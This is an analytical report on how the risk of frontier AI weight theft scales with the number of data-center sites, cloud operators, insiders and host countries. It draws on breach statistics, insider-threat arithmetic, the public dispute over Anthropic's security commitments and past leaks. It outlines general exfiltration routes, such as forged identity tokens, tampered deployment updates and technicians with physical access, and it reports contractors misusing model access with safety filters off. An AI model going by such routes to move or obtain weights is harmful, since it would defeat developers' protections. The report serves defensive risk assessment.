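An analyst who recorded this as one failure affecting 165 customers would greatly overestimate β, the share of risk that comes from common causes, because each leaked password opened one customer's account. If the accounts had been sites holding the same model, each additional site would have added another chance of a leaked password, and the total risk would have grown almost linearly with the number of sites.

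The thefts were not fully independent either. One group carried them out with one method, and the customers shared a service that let them keep using old passwords. A single rule requiring every customer to change passwords regularly would have prevented many of the thefts.

### A rough rate for fleet-wide access

These cases show that one secret or one flaw can give an attacker access to most of a large cloud service. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because they became known for being dramatic and nobody publishes a list of signing keys that stayed safe.

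One rough estimate uses the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, from 2016 to 2025, a total of 30 company-years. The Storm-0558 theft is the only publicly known case in that period of someone using a stolen secret that could open essentially all customer accounts in a major service of one of these companies. The table shows how the estimate changes with the choice of companies and events. The ranges are standard 95% intervals for rare events that occur at a constant rate.

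| What is counted | Events | Company-years | Yearly rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used against customers, all three companies | 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 0.08% to 19% |
| The same, plus the Entra ID flaw | 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 0.8% to 24% |
| Used against customers, Microsoft only | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 56% |
| Used against customers, Amazon and Google only | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 18% |

Even the first range spans a factor of more than 200, and it accounts only for chance. The choice of period is also suspect, because anyone choosing it already knows what happened in 2023. Undetected thefts would make the true rate higher, and the theft in the table was found only because one customer had built its own alert. Improvements since then would lower the rate. AI-driven attacks could raise it again, and the figures stop just before the incidents of autumn 2026.

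Including smaller companies adds events, but the number of comparable companies is even less certain. Seven companies and products had incidents reported in October and November 2026 (Fireworks, Northflank, OpenCode, Chainalysis, WorkOS, Keystone and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models). Three of them had a breach that potentially affected every customer or device, a pace of 18 a year. That is a yearly rate of 1.8% per company if there are 1,000 comparable companies, or 0.18% if there are 10,000. Nobody knows which number is closer, or how many similar breaches went unreported.

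A rate of a few percent per large cloud company is therefore a guess with some evidence behind it. The evidence is enough to rule out zero, and probably a value like 50%. It can't distinguish 0.5% from 5%, a tenfold difference that would change the crossover count by the same factor.

### From reading mail to copying weights

The rate above is how often attackers get into accounts, while q for weights is the chance that the model is stolen. A thief with a forged identity still needs permission to read the stored file, the key that decrypts it and a way to move it out.

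A forged token may open a store of model files just as it opened mailboxes, because cloud storage accepts tokens from the same kind of identity service as email does. Whether the thief can then decrypt the files depends on how the company has arranged its keys. If the service that releases decryption keys accepts the same tokens, encryption adds almost no protection against this thief. If it also requires proof that the request comes from approved hardware running approved software, a forged employee identity isn't enough.

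A thief who controls the deployment system can bypass the login. Servers that run a model already have permission to load and decrypt its weights, and a tampered update would have the same permission. The SolarWinds attack showed how widely such an update can spread. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used a LiteLLM master key that nobody had cancelled to steal tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, then published a software package that stole credentials and installed a back door. For model weights, the closest equivalent to Storm-0558 is probably a compromise of the release process for serving software.

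Model weights are harder to move out unnoticed than email. If an average email takes up 100 kilobytes, the 60,000 taken from the State Department come to about 6 gigabytes. The 2,000-gigabyte model in the earlier example is more than 300 times as large. People also read email from outside the office every day, so the thieves' activity resembled normal use, and the State Department's alert had given false alarms before. Users of an AI model receive only text, and servers don't ordinarily need to send weights to the internet. A company can therefore cap outgoing traffic far more tightly than an email provider could (a later section covers how long a thief would then need).

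But these caps have to work on each network separately, so the number of sites still matters. Suppose a thief gains access to all of an operator's sites at the 3.3% yearly rate, and each site independently has an illustrative 5% chance that its cap has failed. If the thief can search for a site with a failed cap, the yearly risk of losing the weights is 0.17% with one site, 1.5% with 12 and 3.1% with 50. The risk levels off near 3.3%, as it did in the earlier example of a software flaw that some sites have not yet patched.

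A stolen Microsoft key also doesn't open servers at Amazon or Google that use their own identity services. For an AI developer, the rate in the table therefore applies to each operator, not to the whole fleet. If the 12 sites are split equally among three operators, each with the same rate, the total is 1.8% instead of 1.5%. The increase is small because the thief has more keys to steal but fewer sites behind each one. The developer's own signing keys and release process add to this risk, and they can reach every operator's sites at once. None of these cases gives a rate for that part of q.

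## What breach records show about organization size and number of machines

Thefts of model weights are too rare to show whether the risk grows with the size of a fleet, but ordinary security breaches are common enough to compare across organizations of different sizes. If most breaches come from separate weaknesses at each machine or site, an organization ten times larger should have about ten times as many breaches.

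### The exponent g

A convenient way to compare organizations is to assume that the breach rate is proportional to size raised to some power g. When g is 1, risk grows in a straight line with size. When g is near 0, size hardly matters, as one would expect if shared causes dominate. Two groups of firms are enough to calculate it:

g = ln(ratio of breach rates) / ln(ratio of sizes)

Suppose one firm is 100 times larger than another and has four times the breach rate. Then g is ln(4)/ln(100) = 1.39/4.61, or about 0.30, and doubling a firm's size raises its breach rate by 23%. The increase would be 52% if g were 0.6, and 100% if g were 1.

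In the model with a shared risk q and an own-site risk p, the total risk across n sites is roughly q + np. Increasing the number of sites by 1% raises this total by np/(q + np) percent, so g is the fraction of the total risk that comes from the sites' own weaknesses. With the earlier illustrative values of 2% for q and 0.2% for p, g is 0.09 with one site, 0.5 at the crossover count of 10, and 0.83 with 50. If that model is right, g rises as a fleet grows, and no single value of g fits every company.

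This interpretation holds only if "size" means the number of sites and the firms are otherwise alike. Most breach records are far from meeting either condition.

### Breaches by market value and revenue

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) compared companies by market value. They found 735 breaches between 2006 and 2015 at 400 of the 4,950 firms listed on three US stock exchanges. For firms worth between $100 million and $100 billion, the breach rate grew roughly as market value to the power 0.6, so a firm worth 1,000 times as much had about 63 times as many breaches. The rate counts every breach at a firm, including all 17 at the bank HSBC.

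Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the breach rate may depend on the size of a company's largest sub-unit, though they admit that this is simplistic. Earlier research had found that the largest sub-unit grows as company size to the power 2/3, which is close to the 0.6 exponent for breaches. The same research found that the number of sub-units grows only as company size to the power 1/3. A company 1,000 times larger would then have ten times as many sub-units and 63 times as many breaches, which gives a g of 1.8 when size means the number of sub-units. An exponent based on market value can therefore be very different from one based on sites. The 1.8 doesn't show that each new sub-unit is riskier than the last, because the larger company's sub-units are also bigger.

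The most recent large dataset is in the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers 2008 to 2024 and draws on a commercial collection of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. For each revenue band, the table shows the number of incidents relative to the number of firms, and the chance of at least one incident in a year relative to the median organization.

| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to firms, start of series | Incidents relative to firms, latest | Relative chance of any incident |
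|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

The middle columns probably compare each band's share of incidents with its share of firms. If they were incidents per firm, each of the largest firms would now have 620 incidents a year, which is hard to believe. The ratio between two bands is the same under either reading, and g depends only on that ratio.

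The top and bottom bands are open-ended, so comparing the second band with the fifth is safer. Firms in the fifth are about 1,000 times larger and have 37 times as many incidents each, which gives a g of 0.52. Using all six bands, and treating each as ten times larger than the one before, gives 0.61. Both estimates are close to the result for market value, although the two studies probably share many incidents because both rely on public reports.

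The same two bands give a g of 0.84 at the start of the series. The fall to 0.52 in about 15 years is evidence against treating g as a fixed property of computer systems. The Cyentia Institute has no data on the cause, but speculates that criminals have turned to easier targets in larger numbers and that big firms' security budgets have kept up better with their growing networks.

In the last column, g is much lower, at 0.19, partly because a firm with 50 incidents in a year counts the same as a firm with one. The model behind this estimate also leaves out every firm that has never appeared in the incident database. Most of those firms are probably small, since there are many small firms and few of them have incidents on record. Leaving them out makes small firms look more prone to incidents than they are, which lowers g. The incident counts are therefore a better guide to how breaches increase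 with size.

Estimating g from insurance claims instead of public reports requires knowing how many firms of each size were insured, not just how many claims they made. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 98% of 10,402 claims came from firms with revenue under $2 billion. The larger firms had about 116 times the average revenue of the smaller ones. If large firms were 2% of policyholders, g would be zero, and if they were 0.2%, it would be about 0.5.

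### Surveys that ask whether anything happened

Surveys ask firms directly, so they don't depend on public reports. One of the best is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is based on interviews with 2,112 businesses. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, interviewers choose businesses at random, including very small ones that other surveys often omit.

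| Staff | Businesses interviewed | Any breach or attack in a year | Any cyber crime in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1,154 | 42% | 17% |
| 10 to 49 | 507 | 46% | 24% |
| 50 to 249 | 296 | 65% | 41% |
| 250 or more | 155 | 69% | 48% |

These percentages can't go above 100, which makes large firms look safer than they are. Suppose one firm averages three incidents a year and another, ten times larger, averages 30. If incidents occur at random, 95% of firms like the first and nearly all firms like the second will report at least one. The true g is 1, but calculating it from the percentages gives 0.02.

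To undo this, we can convert each percentage P into a rate with −ln(1 − P). Firms in the third band have about five times as many staff as those in the second. For cyber crime, their percentages give a g of 0.33, which rises to 0.41 after the conversion. For any breach or attack, g rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The conversion matters most when the percentages are high. Claims Journal (2020) reports an earlier Cyentia estimate that the 250 largest US firms had about a 50% yearly chance of a breach, against 2% for small and mid-sized firms. Converting these percentages to rates raises the ratio between them from 25 to 34.

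The conversion assumes that incidents are independent, and they probably aren't. Businesses that suffered cyber crime had a median of three crimes in the year but a mean of 19, so a few of them were victims many times. If those are mostly large firms, g is higher than the conversion suggests.

A more serious problem is that the survey counts a fraudulent email as a "breach or attack" even if it fooled nobody. Among businesses that experienced a cyber crime, 93% had one that involved phishing. A firm with more staff has more inboxes, so it would receive more of these emails even if its servers were perfectly secure.

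Cybercrimes other than phishing are closer to a theft of weights. In the latest survey, 6% of large businesses and 3% of all businesses had experienced one, compared with 15% and 4% a year earlier. Most British businesses are tiny. If the typical business has three staff and the typical large one has 600, the calculated g falls from 0.26 to 0.13 in a year. The way computers share weaknesses is unlikely to have changed that fast. Each survey included fewer than 200 large businesses, so a handful of answers can move the result.

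### Hospitals and hospital chains

Hospitals are useful to compare because they do similar work, and US law requires them to report any breach that affects 500 or more patients. *Data Breach Locations, Types, and Associated Characteristics Among US Hospitals* (2018) analyzes 215 such breaches at 185 hospitals between 2009 and 2016. After adjusting for other features such as teaching status, it estimates that the odds of a breach at a hospital with fewer than 100 beds were 0.3 times those at a hospital with 400 or more. For hospitals in between, the odds were 0.6 times those at the largest hospitals.

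If the typical small hospital has 50 beds and the typical large one has 600, g is about 0.5. Even if those bed counts are right, g could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65, because the study's 95% interval for small hospitals runs from 0.2 to 0.6 times the odds for large ones.

The study also found that belonging to a chain of hospitals did not predict a breach. This seems close to the question about weights, since hospitals in a chain often share software and management. If joining a chain leaves each hospital's risk unchanged, a chain with more hospitals would have more breaches, unless the same breaches hit several hospitals at once.

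Relying on this would be a mistake, however. The study sorted healthcare providers into nine categories by name and left out those it classed as "health systems". A break-in at a chain's central computers could well fall into that category, so the data may omit the events that would reveal a shared cause. The breaches it included were mostly local. Theft was the cause at 112 hospitals, and paper records or films were exposed most often. Only 27 hospitals reported hacking, but those incidents affected 4.7 million people.

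Other studies have conflicting results even on whether large hospitals have more breaches. Becker's Hospital Review's *Teaching hospitals, large facilities more prone to data breaches* describes a study of 257 breaches in which breached hospitals had a median of 262 beds, compared with 134 at other hospitals. But *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites one study that found smaller hospitals more at risk and another that linked breaches to more beds and outpatient visits.

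Large hospitals differ from small ones in many other ways, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, hospitals with a breach averaged 349 beds, compared with 225 for the rest. They also spent about three times as much on computer equipment, and 61% were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the others. A teaching hospital gives many students and visiting staff access to records, which could raise its risk whatever its size.

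### Counting websites and servers

Revenue, staff and beds are all stand-ins for the number of places an attacker could try. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, used data on almost 37,000 organizations but knew of no straightforward way to find out how many computers each one had. They used the number of staff instead, which works badly for universities and telecommunications companies because students and customers bring their own machines. They then divided the number of infections by the number of staff, which assumes that g is 1, so the result can't be used to estimate g.

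Web hosting companies are an exception because outsiders can count the websites they host and the internet addresses those websites use. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) examines 45,358 hosting companies and about 131,000 website domains used for phishing in 2015. Most phishing pages are on websites that criminals have broken into. Three measures of size (websites, addresses used for websites, and all addresses assigned to the company) explain about 83% of the variation in phishing between companies. If all three grow together, the published coefficients give a g of about 0.9.

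*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) covers 1,259 companies that host many customers' websites on the same servers. Its coefficients give a g of about 0.95 for phishing and 0.9 for malware, assuming it measures size on the same logarithmic scale as the larger study.

These values are weaker evidence for straight-line growth than they look, because they come from counting compromised websites, and that count grows with size whether or not the websites fail together. Suppose a company hosts 100 websites, each with a 1% chance of being compromised. The expected number of compromised websites is one whether they fail independently or all together. But the chance of losing at least one is 63% if they fail independently and 1% if they all fail together. For weights, only the chance of losing at least one copy matters, so a g near 1 in these studies doesn't show how much of the risk is shared.

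They are still useful for checking the straight-line model's assumption that the risk at each site stays constant as the fleet grows. This is nearly true among hosting companies, where a company ten times larger had only about 10 to 20% fewer compromised websites per website hosted. The result may not carry over to AI developers, because hosting customers choose many of the passwords and programs, whereas an AI developer would make those choices itself.

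The hosting company's own security still made a difference. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* combines signs of careful management, such as up-to-date software, into several scores. A one-unit improvement in the score for web applications was associated with about 70% less phishing, after allowing for size and the other scores. The hosting company explained 20% of the variation in that score and 27% of the variation in a score for the underlying servers, but only 7 to 8% for the two scores that depend more on the website's owner. So the choice of operator can greatly affect the risk at each site, even if the operator's size doesn't.

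The evidence on the number of branches is only suggestive. Wheatley and colleagues observe that banks and consumer services, which deal with customers at many small branches and shops, have frequent but small breaches, while basic industries, which have large central operations, have rare but large ones. They attribute the difference mainly to how often each kind of firm deals with customers, and they did not count branches.

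### What else changes with size

Large firms are more attractive to attackers because they have more money and data to steal. This raises g in every comparison of firms, and could account for all of it. In the Cyentia data, firms with 1,000 times the revenue had 37 times as many incidents, and they could plausibly have attracted 37 times as many serious attacks. A model is equally valuable to a thief whether it runs at 12 sites or 13, so this part of g shouldn't apply to a new site.

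Large firms also detect and report a larger share of their breaches, which raises g further. DSIT warns that small businesses may report fewer incidents because their monitoring is less sophisticated. The table shows how g changes if the larger firms in each comparison noticed or reported twice as large a share of their breaches as the smaller ones. The survey figures include the correction for percentages.

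| Source and what it counts | Ratio of sizes | g as calculated | g after allowing for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues, breaches | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cyentia Institute, incidents | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| *Data Breach Locations, Types, and Associated Characteristics Among US Hospitals*, hospitals with a breach | 12 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| DSIT, businesses with a cyber crime | 5 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

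The factor of two is a guess, but it is enough to cancel the whole effect of size in the British survey. It matters much less when firms differ in size by a factor of 1,000, so comparisons across a wide range of sizes are more reliable. Hospital data have a further reporting problem, because small hospitals have fewer patients, so their breaches are less likely to reach the threshold of 500.

Spending on defence usually lowers g, since a large firm can afford a specialist security team. But *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that security preparedness is lowest among mid-size firms, especially in finance, and higher among both smaller and larger ones. Defence spending should therefore raise g between small and mid-size firms and lower it between mid-size and large ones.

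A low g therefore doesn't prove that shared causes dominate. Firms might have entirely separate weaknesses at each site and still have a low g if larger firms protect each site better than smaller firms do. A poor measure of size also lowers g. If revenue is only a rough guide to the number of machines, some high-revenue firms will have few machines and few breaches, which makes breaches seem to depend less on size than they do.

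Larger firms also depend on more suppliers, and the Cyentia Institute finds that attacks through trusted outside companies disproportionately affect larger firms. This raises g. Whether the same applies to a new inference site depends on who runs it. Another site from an existing operator adds few new suppliers, while the first site from a new operator may add many.

Because there are biases in both directions, a g of 0.5 or 0.6 is weak evidence about weight theft. I think it counts somewhat against both extreme views, because neither strict proportionality to size nor complete independence from it fits the breach counts well. It can't establish that half the risk comes from separate sites, even though the formula for g seems to allow that inference.

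### Why comparing firms does not show the effect of adding a site

Suppose, for illustration, that company A has 10 sites and company B has 100, each company with a shared risk of 1%. A's sites each have an own-site risk of 0.2%, while B's have only 0.05% because B has spent much more on security. A's total risk is about 3% and B's is about 6%, which gives a g of 0.3. If A opened 90 more sites without improving security, its risk would rise to about 19%, and the g for its own expansion would be 0.8. A's managers might expect their risk only to double if they relied on the comparison with B.

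The value of g from breach records could also exaggerate the danger of adding another copy. A firm that is 1,000 times larger has a wider variety of products, subsidiaries and suppliers, along with old systems that few people understand, and much of its extra risk may come from this variety. A new inference site may instead be a close copy of an existing one, with the same software and central accounts.

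A better study would compare the same companies' incidents before and after they open a site. Companies choose when to expand, and they may improve security at the same time, so the study would also need similar companies that did not expand. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* uses it to study what happens after a breach, and researchers could use it to study how breaches change after a hospital chain or cloud company grows. Sites that opened late because of construction delays would make a good comparison group, since the delays probably had nothing to do with security.

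Such a study could not use thefts of weights, because they are too rare. With the earlier illustrative risks, a thirteenth site raises the yearly chance of theft from 4.3% to 4.5%. Researchers would need data from about 180,000 company-years with 12 sites and another 180,000 with 13 to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. They would have to study something more common instead, such as an intruder gaining administrator access to a server.

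For those intrusions, investigators could also record how many sites the intruder could reach and whether the cause was specific to one site or shared across sites. A few hundred cases would give a rough estimate of how many sites a typical opening exposes, which is needed to calculate the whole fleet's risk from the sum of the sites' risks. Cloud companies already investigate serious intrusions, so much of this information may exist in their private incident reports.

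## People with access: how risk grows with staff and operators

Some people can reach the weights without breaking in because their jobs give them access to the machines or to the accounts that control them. Most of these people fall into three groups, only one of which grows directly with the number of sites.

The developer's central engineers maintain the serving software and the control plane. Their access covers every site, so a dishonest engineer is about as dangerous with 12 sites as with 50. An operator's administrators manage its servers and networks remotely and may be able to reach all of its sites. Local technicians replace parts and connect cables, usually in one building.

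Suppose the developer has 100 such engineers, each operator has 100 administrators and each site has 50 technicians. The example company, with two operators and 12 sites, then has 900 people with some kind of access. A thirteenth site adds 50 people if an existing operator runs it and 150 if a new operator does, because a new operator brings all its administrators even if it runs only one site.

The table gives the yearly chance that at least one of these people steals the weights. In the third column, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, and in the fourth, the technicians' chance is 1 in 100,000. All the numbers are illustrative.

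| Fleet | People | Risk if all are equally dangerous | Risk if technicians are a tenth as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sites, two operators | 900 | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| 13 sites, two operators | 950 | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| 13 sites, three operators | 1,050 | 10.0% | 4.5% |

A new operator adds three times as much risk as a new site in the third column, and about 20 times as much in the fourth. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether someone with physical access to a server, but no permission to log in, can copy what it holds.

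### The dispute over cloud employees

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, started a public argument about that question there with his post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argues that a model's weights are at most as secure as the firms that host them. The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. In the version then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised a high level of protection against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams.

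Habryka inferred from the cloud regions offering Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept its weights in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's staff could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine they chose. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

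Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions, but could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the policy did not cover this threat, because an update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders". According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to the same update.

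Habryka had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff, but the policy defines them by their access to systems that process the weights. He estimated that applying this definition to cloud employees would raise the number of sophisticated insiders to between 2,000 and 3,000. Readers of the policy had told him they expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that the definition would cover fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it, and he doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights.

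Karnofsky and Habryka were counting different people, so these replies don't really contradict Habryka's estimate. Karnofsky counted people with permission to use the weights, while Habryka counted anyone who could get to the machines, with or without permission. The policy refers to access to systems, which supports Habryka's way of counting. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had authorized access in mind and, after asking around, still did not know why the policy said something else.

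Under Karnofsky's narrower reading of "sophisticated insider", Anthropic promises to protect the weights from more people, which makes the promise harder to keep. If a technician without permission is not a sophisticated insider, Anthropic has to protect the weights from that technician. Karnofsky accepted this and believed that Anthropic did so, though he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought this unlikely. They did not establish how many people at the cloud companies could reach the weights. By the end, Habryka suggested that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive.

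In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept both the definition and the exclusion, saying that it would have to invest more in security than it had so far to stop such insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends much stricter controls for contractors and all employees, including the chief executive, once AI can automate AI research. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, and it is still unclear whether "contractors" includes a cloud company's technicians.

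### How likely a host is to steal

Habryka gave about a 50% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at roughly zero, because the theft would be a crime and would permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. These are personal guesses, and the 6% is for deciding an attempt is worth the risk, so Habryka's implied chance of a successful theft is lower.

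Even so, the 6% figure helps show what this threat depends on. If the three companies are equally likely to try and decide independently, each has about a 2% chance, and a fourth company like them would raise the total to 7.9%. Another site run by one of the three would add almost no risk, because an executive who wants the weights can already choose among all the company's sites. A new operator might also be less tempted to steal the weights than these three, which all develop their own AI models. Anthropic's current policy suggests that developers under a common safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, but no such regime exists yet.

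A commenter on the post objected that Habryka had confused being near a machine with having access to its data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that someone with unlimited access to the hardware could still get the data out.

Both could be right, in which case the design protects the weights from Amazon's remote administrators but not from a technician with the right tools and enough time. The number of people at each site would then matter more than the table's last column suggests, and the number of operators would matter less.

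### From headcount to yearly risk

Habryka's two headcounts give very different risks. If each of N people independently has a yearly chance r of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − (1 − r)^N, the same formula as for sites. The table again uses an illustrative r of 1 in 10,000.

| People with access | Any one person can steal the weights | Any two people must collude |
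|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 3.7% |

Nobody has published a figure for r, but 18% a year looks high. If four companies each had 2,000 such people for three years, the chance that none of them lost its weights this way would be 9%. No cloud company's staff are publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is mild evidence that fewer people have usable access, or that each is less likely to steal, although a careful thief might have gone undetected.

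The per-person chance of theft also has to include people who never intend to steal anything. Another commenter on Habryka's post observed that criminals commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. A company that promises to keep out organized criminals therefore can't ignore its insiders altogether, and if it has thousands of insiders, it has more accounts to protect.

### Requiring two people

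Anthropic already listed two-party authorization among its protections for weights in May 2025. The rule lowers the risk a lot, but it also makes the risk more sensitive to the number of staff. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are dishonest in the same year is r². As long as the result is small, the yearly chance of a theft is therefore close to

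N²r²/2

When theft takes two people, doubling the staff roughly quadruples the risk. Going from 100 people to 2,000 multiplies it by about 350, compared with about 18 when one person is enough. A two-person rule therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 200 with 100 people, but only about 10 with 2,000.

A company can avoid most of this growth by restricting who may approve whose requests. Suppose the 2,000 people are spread equally over 20 sites, and two people can steal the weights only if they work at the same site. Each site has 100 people and a risk of 0.005%, so the total risk is about 0.1% instead of 1.8%. The total is also roughly proportional to the number of sites again. With 40 such sites it would be 0.2%, compared with 6.2% if any two of the 4,000 people could collude.

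People who work in the same building know each other, though, which makes collusion easier. The company could instead require someone on a central team of 50 to approve every request from a site. A theft would then take one dishonest person in each group, and the two would probably be strangers. With 2,000 local staff, the risk would be about 0.09%, and it would still grow no faster than the number of local staff.

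However, requiring engineers to get a colleague's approval before copying a model file doesn't stop a technician from reading the weights out of a running machine. If the rule covers only the 100 central engineers in the first example, their part of the risk falls from 1.0% to 0.005%, but the total falls only from 8.6% to 7.7%. To cover the other 800 people, the developer would need each operator to enforce a similar rule, such as never letting anyone work alone on a machine that holds the weights.

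### Whether people act independently

The collusion figures assume that people turn dishonest independently, which is too optimistic because a thief who needs a partner can try to recruit one. They also assume that any two dishonest people can work together, which is too pessimistic for a large organization, where two dishonest people among 2,000 may never find each other.

Suppose one in ten would-be thieves persuades a colleague to help. The yearly risk is then about 0.1% with 100 people, roughly 20 times the figure in the table, and about 2% with 2,000. It then grows in proportion to the number of staff rather than the square of that number, because it depends on how many people might start a plot. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 also do not seem to have acted independently. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon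 filters off* (2026) reports that a few of them exploited the same flaw.

Colleagues also share an employer, which may be bad at screening the people it hires. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons, through its platforms for collecting human feedback. Outside vendors had vetted them, and by Anthropic's account many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. These people could use the models but could not copy the weights. The case is still relevant to adding operators, because a developer may know little about how another firm chooses its staff. Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

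Bad vetting changes the arithmetic because it raises the risk from all of an operator's staff at once. Suppose an operator has 2,000 staff and there is a 10% chance that its vetting is poor. If it is poor, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights this year. If not, nobody would steal them. Averaged over both cases, the chance is 1 in 10,000 per person.

| 2,000 people | Everyone independent | Shared vetting |
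|---|---|---|
| One person can steal the weights | 18% | 8.6% |
| Two people must collude | 1.8% | 5.9% |

As with sites that share a cause of failure, the chance of at least one thief falls and the chance of two in the same year rises. This is another reason to take the second approver from a different organization, which probably hires differently.

Headcount predicts risk even less well when an intelligence service is recruiting insiders. If the service can approach ten people a year and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, it has a 9.6% chance of recruiting at least one that year, whether the company has 100 people with access or 2,000. A larger workforce helps mainly by giving the service a better choice of targets, such as people with large debts or relatives in its country. A state could also recruit two insiders and introduce them to each other.

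### Leaks by people who had permission

The best-known leaks of model weights happened without anyone breaking through a company's security. In February 2023, Meta began giving its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, on March 3, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. In January 2024, a model from Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

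The number of recipients clearly mattered in these cases, because each one had a complete file and could pass it on. But the cases are a poor basis for estimating r at a cloud company. Meta was sharing its model with outside researchers and Mistral with early customers, so the recipients may have thought that passing on a copy would do little harm. A data center technician isn't given a copy, and would have to get past technical barriers and commit an obvious crime to get one.

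The closest later case involved use of a model, not possession of its weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a group had been using Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

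The leak apparently came from outside the 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems, and the dates suggest that this was the incident with the data-labelling contractors. Lindner was right to expect a leak from a model with so many users, but counting the staff at the 40 companies would have missed the people who caused it.

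## Host countries: legal orders, seizure and physical access

A technician who would never steal the weights might still hand them over if a court ordered it. A government can give orders to every operator and employee on its territory and search any building there, and it could lose control of all those buildings in a war. Sites in the same country therefore share risks that the rest of the fleet may not. A government willing to take a model needs only one site that holds it, so the developer is about as exposed to that government with one site on its soil as with ten. It makes sense to measure this threat by the number of countries that host the model, rather than the number of sites.

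### Ten sites in one country or in ten

Without operators and regions, the earlier formula for layered risks, where c is each country's yearly risk and C is the number of countries, becomes

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)^C (1 − p)^n

The table compares two ways of placing ten sites. It uses the earlier values of 2% for q and 0.2% for p. These values and those of c are illustrative.

| Country risk (c) | Ten sites in one country | Ten sites in ten countries |
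|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.3% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 13.1% |

If c is 0.3%, an eleventh site in the same country as the first ten adds 0.19 percentage points of risk, while one in a second country adds 0.48. But ten countries at 0.03% each carry no more combined risk than one at 0.3%. The choice of hosts can therefore matter as much as their number, and, as with sites, one high-risk host can account for most of the total.

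Site locations alone don't give the right value of C, because the operator's home government can also give the operator orders. Ten sites rented from an American company are exposed to two governments if they are all in France, and to 11 if they are in ten different countries outside the United States. The home government's power doesn't grow when the operator opens another site abroad, so it is more like part of the operator's shared risk.

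### Orders served on the operator

The best-known law of this kind is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. It requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States, according to the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

In 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, about data that French public bodies store with the company. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux could not guarantee that the data would never go to the US government. PPC Land reports that he testified under oath on June 10. ActuIA quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

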